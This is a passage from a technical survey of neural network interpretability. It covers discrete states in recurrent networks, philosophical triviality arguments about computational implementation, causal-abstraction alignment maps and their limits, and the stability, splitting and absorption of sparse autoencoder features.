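Adding noise during training can also produce discrete states. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added random noise to the input of each of 20 tanh units. Noise changes a tanh unit's output less when that output is near −1 or 1 than when it is near the middle of its range, so training pushed the active units to the extremes. On the third Tomita language, only four units stayed active. Their values formed eight compact clusters with consistent transitions, and minimization reduced these to the correct five states.

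Oliva and Lago-Fernández then tested for the kind of robustness that Casey's theorem assumes. When they started networks at random points near a cluster, the hidden states returned to cluster centres within a few steps. They also ran the networks on strings of a million symbols, after training them on strings of at most about 100. The noise-trained networks made no errors, while an ordinary LSTM began to fail at around 300,000 symbols on the third Tomita language and much earlier on a task that required remembering the first symbol. Maass and Sontag's theorem rules out solving the second task under Gaussian noise, but only for strings of unlimited length.

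Counting the clusters in a network's hidden states can greatly overstate its memory. The hidden states of one network trained on base-4 addition formed 14 clusters, but only one unit fed back into the recurrent layer. That unit presumably stores the carry, the only thing the network has to remember from one digit to the next.

Designers have also built discrete states into networks. Wiles and colleagues describe a network by Zeng and colleagues (1994) that discretizes the signals it feeds back to itself, which keeps its states stable. In the same year, Das and Mozer combined ordinary training with a clustering procedure that treats each hidden state as a noisy copy of one of a few discrete states and replaces it with an estimate of the original. In such networks the partition is part of the mechanism, so an analyst who reports it is not imposing structure. But because the designer chose the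 partition, it is little evidence of what training would have produced without it.

The evidence is less clear for transformers. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on modular subtraction and found no clear merging in its hidden states. Its attention patterns did split and then merge, much as the recurrent network's hidden states had, but it is not known how such mergers would form an algorithm.

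### Discrete sources and continuous beliefs

A network can also represent a discrete process faithfully without having discrete states. Imagine a source with two hidden states, A and B. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and otherwise a 0. After each symbol it switches state with probability 0.1. A predictor sees only the symbols, so the best it can do is to keep track of p, the probability that the source is now in A. Bayes' rule gives the update:

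- after a 1, p' = 0.1 + 0.8 · 0.8p / (0.2 + 0.6p)
- after a 0, p' = 0.1 + 0.8 · 0.2p / (0.8 − 0.6p)

Starting from p = 0.5, each 1 in a run of 1s raises p, to 0.74, 0.835, 0.862 and so on. Each value gives a different probability for the next symbol. The strict probabilistic definition therefore gives infinitely many classes of equivalent histories, although the source has only two states.

An analyst who knew about the source's two states might divide the predictor's hidden states into "probably A" and "probably B", with a threshold at p = 0.5. Closure would fail because the same cell and symbol can lead to different cells. For example, a 0 takes p from 0.74 to 0.43 but from 0.862 to 0.59. The value of p satisfies the closure equation exactly, because p and the next symbol determine the next p. Here the continuous description depends least on the analyst's choices, and the two-state description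 is imposed on the predictor even though it is true of the source. Rounding p to a fine grid would give a finite machine that approximates how p actually changes.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that trained transformers represent probabilities over the hidden states of the source that generates their data. One source, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. Each belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the beliefs produced by different histories form a fractal there. Across all inputs, a linear projection of the transformer's final activations onto a plane closely matched the predicted fractal. Closer matches were associated with lower prediction error.

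An accidental match is less likely for a fractal than for a few clusters because a fractal is more intricate. But the projection depends on knowing the true beliefs, which come from a source the researchers defined. Nobody has such a source for a language model trained on ordinary text. The match is good evidence that the transformer contains the information in a simple form, but like the linear probes in the Manhattan experiments, it does not establish that the transformer uses that information. The transformer also may not compute each belief from the previous one, as the equations do, because attention gives it access to all the earlier positions.

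## Mappings that can fit any algorithm to any network

The researchers who found beliefs about Mess3 in a transformer's activations used a linear projection, which belongs to a narrow family of maps. Matching a system's states to a machine's states is much easier if any map is allowed. Kolen and Pollack's rotating point had two descriptions of different complexity, but several philosophers have argued that unrestricted maps make the task too easy, because they allow almost any object to be described as any machine.

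### A rock and a wall

The argument starts from a natural definition of running a computation, which *Computation in Context* (2024) calls the simple mapping account. Under this account, a physical system implements a machine if someone can group the system's states and match the groups to the machine's states so that the transitions agree.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that ordinary objects meet this definition for every finite automaton. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through Putnam's construction. The example uses a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and a machine that reads no input and alternates between two states, A and B.

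1. Radiation and gravity from outside act on the rock like a clock, so its complete physical state is never the same twice.
2. Let s1 be the set of all physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. These sets do not overlap, because no state recurs.
3. Define a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and b as "s2 or s4 or s6".
4. Match a with A and b with B. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the machine requires.

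For a different machine without input, the analyst writes down the states it would go through and groups the minutes accordingly.

John Searle made a similar claim in 1990 about the wall behind him, which he said was running the word processor WordStar. *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak, 2012) explains his reasoning. A brick wall contains more than 10^25 atoms in constant motion, so some pattern in that motion almost certainly has the same structure as the electrical activity in a computer running the program. Searle did not identify the pattern, whereas Putnam's construction gives a method for finding one. Searle concluded that computational descriptions are relative to an observer.

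Chalmers doubts that anyone can define "natural" precisely enough to reject groups such as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" as unnatural. Sprevak points out that a computer's own states are often groups of this kind, made up of electrical signals in many different places.

### States and inputs that did not occur

Chalmers replies that implementation depends on what a system would have done as well as what it did. A rock in state a must go on to state b even if conditions around it are slightly different. If the machine also has states C and D that this run never reached, the rock needs physical states for those too, with the right transitions between them. Putnam's construction guarantees neither, because it reproduces only one run of the machine, and many different machines could have produced the same run.

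But Chalmers then shows that any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without input, even under the stronger definition. The clock passes reliably through a series of different states, and the dial stays in whatever position someone sets. With the dial in its first position, the mapping matches the clock's successive states to the automaton's successive states. If some automaton states are left over, the mapping starts another series from one of them with the dial in its second position, and so on until none remain. Every transition is then reliable, including those that never happen.

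The toy parity network contains such a clock, because the size of its hidden state grows in the same steps whatever the input. If we group the first, third, fifth and so on of these sizes as A, and the rest as B, the network alternates between A and B forever. Closure holds at every hidden state the network can reach.

A machine that reads input is harder to imitate because, unlike a clock, it can branch. Chalmers again finds a way to do it, using a system that records its inputs so that every input history leaves it in a different state. An analyst can work out which state a given machine would be in after each history and match it to the system's state after the same history. With a dial for the states that no input reaches, the system implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour. For example, a device that always outputs 0, with a recorder and a dial attached, implements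 a machine that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 either way.

In some of van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks, the hidden states never merged. These networks are recorders of this kind for their training strings. If an analyst may group the hidden states freely, such a network implements the two-state parity machine on those strings, as well as every larger machine that gives the same answers.

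The demand for counterfactuals therefore constrains behaviour considerably but internal workings very little. To constrain the workings, Chalmers replaced single states with lists of components. Each component must have its own region of the physical system, and every combination of component values must lead to the right transition. A simple recorder fails this test because mixing parts of different records gives the wrong next state. Chalmers could still construct a false implementation by copying the whole previous state into every component at each step. With three components, this implementation triples in size each step and is about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps, so no realistic system could work this way.

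Critics have raised several objections to the reply. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends the claim, weaker than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. Chalmers had already argued that implementing a trace is not enough to implement the automaton. The disagreement matters less for neural networks than for rocks, because an analyst can run the network on inputs it did not receive during the original run.

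Sprevak argues that the new definition still does not block the triviality arguments, and that lists of components do not suit every kind of computer. For example, a Turing machine keeps its data on a tape and its control states in a head, but Chalmers's translation puts both in one list. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, objects that theories designed to avoid triviality still allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. Chalmers accepts this, since one computer can run several programs, but replies that very few systems implement any given complex machine. This answers Putnam, but is less help in determining which algorithm a particular network uses.

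### Swapping activations

Neural network researchers now often use causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed system, to judge whether a network implements an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this theory to define implementation precisely. The analyst proposes a high-level algorithm with a few variables and says which part of the network corresponds to each. The network implements the algorithm only if changing each part has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable.

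The paper's main example is a task with two pairs of items. The correct output is "yes" if both pairs contain identical items or both contain different ones, and "no" otherwise. In the algorithm, the variable B1 represents whether the items in the first pair are identical, and B2 represents the same for the second pair. The algorithm outputs "yes" if B1 and B2 are equal.

Geiger and colleagues also describe a small network that does this. Its first layer has four units. The first two have equal activations exactly when the first pair is identical, and the other two do the same for the second pair. An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no". (Two of the output weights are printed as 0.99 but have to be −0.99, or the network answers wrongly when both pairs differ.)

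An interchange intervention runs the network on a base input but replaces some activations with those from another input, the source. Here the analyst replaces the activations of the two units that correspond to B1.

| Run | First pair | Second pair | First-layer units | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Source | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
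| Base with the source's first two units | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | yes |

After the swap, the algorithm's values for the first pair (from the source) and the second pair (from the base) are both "different", so it outputs "yes". The network also outputs "yes", although it outputs "no" for each input on its own. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

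A trained network rarely has separate units for each of the algorithm's variables, so the analyst first transforms the hidden state h with an invertible alignment map φ. The analyst then swaps some coordinates of φ(h), uses the inverse of φ to turn the result back into activations, and lets the network continue from there. Distributed alignment search trains φ to make the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The original version of the method used a rotation for φ. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the two-pair task, no sets of units matched the variables directly, but a rotation revealed the variables.

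### A perfect map always exists

Chalmers had relied on the rule that each component has its own region, and the alignment map relaxes that rule. He warned in 1996 that if an arbitrary global mapping may set the value of each component, a list of components is no harder to implement than a single state. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a result of this kind for neural networks. It rests on five assumptions:

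1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs never produce the same hidden state, at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it without a tie.
4. The algorithm fits into the network, with one unit per variable in the right order and at least one spare unit in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these, every algorithm for the task has an invertible alignment map under which the network matches it perfectly, whichever variables the analyst swaps.

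The proof builds the map layer by layer. Because only countably many hidden states ever occur and there are uncountably many real numbers, the map can give each hidden state a code in which any one coordinate identifies the state, and so determines the value of any variable up to that point in the algorithm.

Next, the map has to produce the right answers after swaps. Suppose we use the base and source inputs from the table and swap B1 between them in another network that solves the task. The coordinate for B1 now identifies the source, and the remaining coordinates identify the base. If no ordinary run produces this mixed code, the inverse map can send it to any unused hidden state. The algorithm outputs "yes", so we choose a hidden state from which the network outputs "yes". Assumption 3 ensures that uncountably many are available, and there are only countably many mixed codes, so an unused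 one always remains.

The network contributes very little to this match, because the person building the map works out what the algorithm would answer and then picks activations that make the network give that answer. The method resembles Chalmers's false implementation, in which every component records everything. A physical system built that way would soon run out of space, but a network with real-valued activations would not, because a real number has unlimited digits.

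Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the proof does not strictly apply to networks in use. Other assumptions can also fail, such as the assumption that different inputs produce different hidden states. A layer of ReLU units can break it, though Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random real-valued weights almost surely do not. The theorem still shows that intervening on a network does not prevent triviality if the alignment map may be any invertible function. It does not show whether anyone could find such a map from a limited set of examples, which Sutter and colleagues tested by experiment.

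### Untrained networks that pass the test

Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as nonlinear alignment maps and compared them with rotations. They first tested a three-layer network with 16 units per layer, trained on the two-pair task. With rotations, IIA for the algorithm with B1 and B2 dropped substantially at the third layer, which suggests that the two comparisons are easiest to find earlier in the network. With nonlinear maps, IIA was close to perfect at every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about where the comparisons are located.

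Sutter and colleagues then tried networks with random weights. The most complex map reached over 80% IIA at the first layer in the best of five runs, although these networks had not been trained on the task. But an algorithm that copies the first item into a variable and computes the answer from there stayed at about 50% under every kind of map, even in trained networks. They think the maps were too small to fit this algorithm, since the hidden states do seem to contain the first item.

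The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, and a task called indirect object identification. A sentence introduces two people, one of them then gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest of the four model sizes tested, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But nonlinear maps gave near-perfect IIA for randomly initialized models of every size. The trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters scored lower than their untrained versions.

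A network that cannot do the task can still have high IIA because IIA measures its answers after swaps. The map and its inverse cancel out when nothing is swapped, so the network gives its own answer, but during a swap the map can steer it to the right one. High IIA therefore means little if the network's accuracy without swaps is poor.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with its accuracy. The linear result is more informative than the eight-layer one because the linear score depended on what the model had learned.

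### Restricting the map

These results are an argument for allowing only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues add another, that if a linear function can extract some information, later parts of the system can probably read it easily too. But a network may not store everything linearly. They cite small recurrent networks that remember a sequence by giving each position a different order of magnitude, so one line in activation space can hold the same symbol at several positions.

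In 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model in which a nonlinear representation carried a causal variable. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that such models encode syntactic structure nonlinearly. Both claims can be true, since activations can contain information that doesn't affect the output.

Linearity is also only a partial safeguard. In some of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the IIA of a linear map was higher than the network's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that swapping a linear subspace can change a network's answer by activating a parallel pathway, without directly controlling the feature the analyst meant to change.

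An invented network shows how this can happen. A unit w is 1 when the answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". A second unit, u, copies w, but nothing later in the network uses u. A third, v, is 0 on every input. The network answers "yes" when w + 3v is positive and "no" when it is negative.

Suppose an analyst looks only at u and v, rotates them by 45 degrees, and swaps the coordinate along which both increase together. If the base answer is "no" and the source answer is "yes", the swap changes u from −1 to 0 and v from 0 to 1. The output becomes −1 + 3 = 2, so the answer changes to "yes". Swaps in the other direction also work, so the IIA is 100%. But the network normally uses w, and deleting u and v would not change any of its ordinary answers.

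Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method rather than a fundamental flaw, and that they depend on how causality is defined. In the invented network, the swapped coordinate controls the answer in the sense that changing it changes the output, but it plays no part in how the network normally reaches an answer. An analyst who wants to steer the network may only need to know the effect of changing the coordinate, but one who wants to explain the network's ordinary behaviour needs to know about w.

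Another option is to allow complex maps but weigh their complexity against their accuracy. Researchers who debated the same trade-off for probes proposed measuring how much a probe could memorize, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or choosing the probe with the shortest description. Sutter and colleagues say that this debate was never resolved, and they see no principled way to make the trade-off for alignment maps. An analyst can report IIA at several levels of complexity, as they did for Pythia, but there is no accepted rule for how complex a map can be before the map, rather than the network, computes the algorithm.

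Analysts can avoid having to define simplicity by requiring that a map generalize. The nonlinear maps for Pythia worked on test sentences that were not in the training data. But when Sutter and colleagues trained and tested a map on separate sets of names, IIA on the test set was low, which suggests that the map had learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for their order. The result of such a test therefore still depends on what the analyst changes between training and testing.

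### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but are still inclined to allow any invertible translation in their definition of implementation, because such a translation shows how one could, in principle, control the network in terms of the algorithm. They add that an algorithm can explain little about a network that implements it.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with another circuit for the two-pair task. One part, D1, records whether the first pair is identical, and another, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four items. No part compares the second pair on its own. But if we define B2 as whether D1 and D2 agree, an invertible translation turns the circuit into the original algorithm. Intervening on B1 is then awkward, because to set it to "identical" we have to fix D1 and also rewire D2 to compare only the second pair. Many people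 would deny that this circuit really uses the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation.

For them, a good explanation helps to predict what a system will do on new inputs or after further training. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by judging each pair and comparing the judgements, we would expect the child to solve it with arrows too. Similarly, the corresponding variable in a network should take the right value for new kinds of items. This is unlikely if the alignment map doesn't reflect how the network works. They cite a 2025 study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

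An algorithm that fits a network imperfectly can sometimes explain more than one that fits it perfectly. Suppose a network gives a wrong answer because it treats two different items as identical. An algorithm with a special exception for that pair would fit the network exactly. The same algorithm without the exception fits slightly less well, but it lets us explain the wrong answer by saying that the network misjudged the pair.

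Part of the defence overstates how hard the unwanted maps are to find. Geiger and colleagues say that multi-layer reversible networks could not learn the maps that Sutter and colleagues had proved to exist. This holds for the algorithm that copies the first item, but reversible networks learned near-perfect maps for other algorithms, even with untrained language models. The argument from generalization is stronger, and the failure on new names supports it.

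Under the liberal definition, if a network solves a task by memorizing the answer to every input and meets the theorem's other assumptions, it implements every algorithm for that task that fits into it. Saying that it implements one of them therefore adds no information beyond its answers, unless the analyst also restricts the map or uses the algorithm to make a prediction that could fail.

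## Feature dictionaries as a way of dividing activation space

An alignment map needs an algorithm to match, and nobody has a candidate algorithm for most of what a language model does. Since about 2023, many researchers have instead trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to supply a vocabulary for describing the model's activations. The SAE learns a large dictionary of vectors, called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to name each feature by reading the text that activates it.

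Researchers developed the method because single units often react to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a network stores more features than it has units, so their directions have to overlap. Researchers hope a sparse autoencoder can separate the features.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be an activation vector with n numbers. The encoder computes m feature activations, where m is usually much larger than n:

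f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

The function σ sets most of these activations to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant vector. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes codes that use many features, and the analyst sets its weight λ. The main variants differ in how they keep the codes sparse. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describe or compare these variants.

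| Variant | How it limits the active features |
|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | Sets negative values to zero and penalizes the sum of the activations, which also shrinks the activations that remain |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest activations for each input, so no penalty is necessary |
| BatchTopK | Keeps an average of k activations per input over a batch, so some inputs get more than others |
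| JumpReLU | Gives each feature its own learned threshold and sets anything below it to zero |
| Matryoshka | Trains nested dictionaries together, so that the first features have to reconstruct the input without the later ones |

### Overlapping features, separate cells

A dictionary turns a continuous vector into a discrete description in the sense that each input activates a finite set of features. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison with a partition exact. In the ReLU version, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space and inactive on the other. These active regions overlap, so the features are not themselves the cells of a partition, but we can define cells by grouping inputs that activate exactly the same features. Each cell is convex, and every input lies in exactly one cell, except for points on the boundaries.

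A TopK dictionary with 16,384 features and k = 64 divides activation space into up to about 4 × 10^180 cells, one for each possible set of active features, but inputs will only ever activate a tiny fraction of these sets. By comparison, k-means, the clustering method behind many extracted automata, produces one cell per centre, so 16,384 centres give only 16,384 cells.

A dictionary keeps more information about each input than a clustering does. K-means records only which cell an input falls in, but a sparse autoencoder also records how strongly each feature is active, so it can distinguish two inputs in the same cell. Budd and colleagues therefore treat sparse autoencoders as a generalization of k-means. They also show that fitting separate directions in every cell would give more accurate reconstructions. But the third number in one cell's code would then be unrelated to the third number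 in another's. Sharing directions between cells makes reconstructions somewhat less accurate, but allows a feature to have the same meaning in every cell.

Feature dictionaries share much of the partition problem. The analyst chooses the number of features and the level of sparsity, and training places the boundaries wherever they help reconstruction, so a boundary need not mark a difference that affects the network's computation. The problem is most serious when the analyst ignores the magnitudes and reads only which features are on, because the description is then an ordinary partition. The dictionary also depends on the training text, just as an extracted automaton depends on the test strings.

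Closure does not carry over to dictionaries, because a dictionary has no transition rule. Researchers add something similar later, when they connect features into graphs. In an extracted automaton, conflicting transitions can reveal a misplaced boundary, but a dictionary offers no comparable check. Dictionaries also have no counterpart to minimization or to Shalizi and Moore's unique coarsest refinement. The training loss measures only how accurately a dictionary reconstructs activations and how few features it uses, and many dictionaries can do about equally well on both.

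### Different seeds

A random seed sets a sparse autoencoder's initial weights. The seed has nothing to do with the network under study, so if two seeds give different features, the network alone did not determine those features.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares dictionaries that differ only in the random seed used to train them. For a feedforward layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features in each dictionary, only 30% of the features in one had a counterpart in the other. For a layer of the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features in each, 42% did. Even when nine Pythia dictionaries were compared, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight.

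Some of the unmatched features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly well where the feature would be active. Its closest counterpart in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

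Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear under another seed. The mean probability was about 0.75. Of the features, 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

The two headline figures look contradictory, but they come from different set-ups.

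| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Llama 3 8B, feedforward layer | GPT-2, main stream of activations at layer 7 |
| Features per dictionary | About 131,000 | 16,384 |
| What has to match | Encoder weights and decoder directions, with the same counterpart for both | Decoder directions only |
| Pairing | One to one | Several features may share a counterpart |
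| Result | 30% | About 0.75 |

Both figures are effectively the average share of one dictionary's features that have a match in another, and both use a cosine threshold of 0.7. The pairing rule probably explains little of the gap, since switching to the alternative barely changed the matches in either paper. The extra requirement on encoder weights makes the first test stricter. Dictionary size probably matters too, because Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap falls as dictionaries grow, and the Llama dictionaries were eight times as large. Neither paper applies its test to the other's dictionaries, so we don't know how much of the gap each difference explains.

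Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether the unstable features matter. These features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings much more often (39% against 11%). Removing unstable features worsened reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for their rarity. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that many unmatched features have good descriptions, because a feature can be easy to describe and still contribute little.

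Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across dictionaries, but they were not random directions, because the subspace they covered in one dictionary also fitted the unstable features of other dictionaries well. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that training with different seeds produces different axes for the same region. In a test on artificial data, they confined 20 of 100 true features to a plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly under every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The test shows that the mechanism is possible, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model. The shared subspace in GPT-2 is also large, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, so it only loosely constrains where an unstable feature can point.

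Two runs that produce identical dictionaries could still describe the same input differently. For example, a dictionary could consist of four unit vectors in a plane, at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, with two allowed to be active. The point (1, 1) is the sum of the vectors at 0° and 90°. It is also 0.73 times the sum of the vectors at 30° and 60°. Both descriptions are exact, and they share no features. They have the same TopK loss, but the second has a lower L1 penalty because its activations add up to 1.46 instead of 2.

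In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that, for some dictionaries, no continuous encoder is unique: another encoder always exists that reconstructs equally well but activates different features on some inputs. They therefore call a sparse autoencoder identifiable only if independent runs produce the same dictionary and the same codes, apart from the order and sign of the features.

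They also give conditions under which the codes are nearly unique. The most important concerns any two sets of features that actually occur. If D is the matrix of feature directions, every code z that uses only features from the two sets combined must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ. In other words, decoding must roughly preserve the length of a code. The four vectors in the plane fail this test badly. Subtracting one description of (1, 1) from the other gives a code that is not zero but decodes to zero. Reconstruction must also be good, and features must occur in varied combinations, since nothing in the data can separate two features that always occur together.

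### Splitting and absorption

Dictionary size has a more systematic effect than the seed. A small dictionary may have one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger one has separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It resembles refining a partition, but no closure condition determines when to stop.

Leask and colleagues tested whether any dictionary size gives what they call canonical units, a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones to see whether reconstruction improved. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding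 such features to the smaller dictionary usually improved reconstruction, so it was incomplete.

Larger dictionaries fill some gaps left by smaller ones, but some of their features are combinations of simpler features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine features, one for each combination, can do so with only one active. If the dictionary has room, the sparsity penalty therefore favours a "blue square" feature over separate features for "blue" and "square", even if the network represents colour and shape independently.

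Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. This is good evidence that the original features can be divided. It does not show that the parts are indivisible, since they come from another dictionary whose size the analyst chose, and they explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions.

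The sparsity penalty can also leave gaps in a feature. Since every pig is a mammal, a text about pigs should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a dictionary can use one fewer activation by learning "pig" and "mammals except pigs" instead. Researchers call this absorption. Because of it, a feature for words starting with S may activate on 95% of those words and fail on the rest for no obvious reason. Someone who names the feature after its most typical examples would probably miss the exceptions.

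*A is for Absorption* (2024) found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries, and more splitting in sparser ones. To detect splitting, the study tested how well the single best feature identified words starting with a given letter, then added a second feature. The second feature made little difference for N but helped considerably for L, which showed that the dictionary had divided L between at least two features. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven types of dictionary and found that Matryoshka dictionaries had the best absorption scores but were slightly worse at reconstruction. Absorption therefore depends partly on the training method.

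Fidelity does not determine the right dictionary size either. Leask and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with reconstructions and measured how much of the model's predictive ability survived, on a scale where replacing the activations with zeros scores 0 and leaving them unchanged scores 1. The dictionary with 768 features scored 0.915, and the one with 98,304 scored 0.980. The score rose with every increase in size, so choosing by score would mean always choosing the largest dictionary available. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything.

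Some dictionaries of different sizes contain similar features. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (Varadi, Marosi and Antal, 2025) compared dictionaries for a transformer that generates molecules. In early layers, features in a small dictionary had a mean similarity above 0.92 to their closest matches in one four times as large. Because the comparison starts from the small dictionary's features, a high score does not show what the additional features in the larger dictionary represent.

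### Cutting a circle into arcs

The choice of dictionary size is hardest to justify when the network represents a continuous quantity. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1, as they might for the time of day. If one feature is active at a time, k evenly spaced features divide the circle into k arcs. With a fixed activation strength, the reconstruction is always the midpoint of an arc, and the largest error is the distance from the midpoint to either end, 2·sin(π/(2k)).

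| Features | Largest error, one active at fixed strength | Largest error, one active at the best strength | Largest error, two active at the best strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

With one active feature, dividing the circle into more arcs always reduces the reconstruction error, but the circle itself has no correct number of arcs. Letting the feature's strength vary changes little, since it only moves the reconstruction towards or away from the circle's centre. With two active features, any point can be reconstructed exactly by combining the features on either side of it. Dictionaries of 4, 8 and 32 features therefore do equally well, and the error can't be used to choose between them.

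The positions of the arcs are just as arbitrary. Rotating the whole dictionary by any angle leaves every number in the table unchanged, so if the activations are spread evenly around the circle, two training runs with different seeds may put the edges in different places.

The usual seed test would not detect this. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, and with four or more evenly spaced features, one is always within 45° of any direction in the plane. Every feature would therefore count as reappearing, even if the second dictionary's arcs were centred on the boundaries between the first dictionary's arcs. A high reappearance rate is evidence that the dictionaries have features in roughly the same directions, but not that their boundaries are the same.

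*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, reports a curve of this kind in a deployed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To decide where to break lines in fixed-width text, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. A dictionary had ten features for this count, each active over a range. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider for higher counts.

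Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The ten features divided this curve into overlapping stretches. For most counts, two features were active, and their relative strengths gave a position between them, much as in the last column of the table. Reconstructions from the ten features followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

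The next step is also simpler to describe using the curve. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which lets the model detect that the end of the line is near. Described in terms of features, the same operation is a long list of interactions between pairs of features. Gurnee and colleagues accept both descriptions as true but say that the discrete one carries a "complexity tax".

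Their results also count against treating the divisions as arbitrary. Dictionaries of three sizes gave counting features with very similar ranges, which Gurnee and colleagues call canonical. They suggest that the start of the line anchors the first feature and so fixes the others. A circle has no such starting point. Some splitting still occurred, with three features covering roughly the same counts but responding differently to line width. Because the comparison varied only dictionary size, the agreement might depend on the kind of dictionary they used.

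In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a manifold, by which they mean a curve or curved surface in activation space. It can *capture* the manifold with a small group of features that are active together and act as coordinates. It can *shatter* the manifold into pieces, with different features active in each. Or it can *dilute* the manifold across many overlapping and partly redundant features.

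In artificial data made from known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices, the dictionaries shattered the shapes when the analyst's sparsity setting allowed very few active features per input, captured them with about four, and diluted them with many. The shapes stayed the same, so the differences came entirely from the setting.

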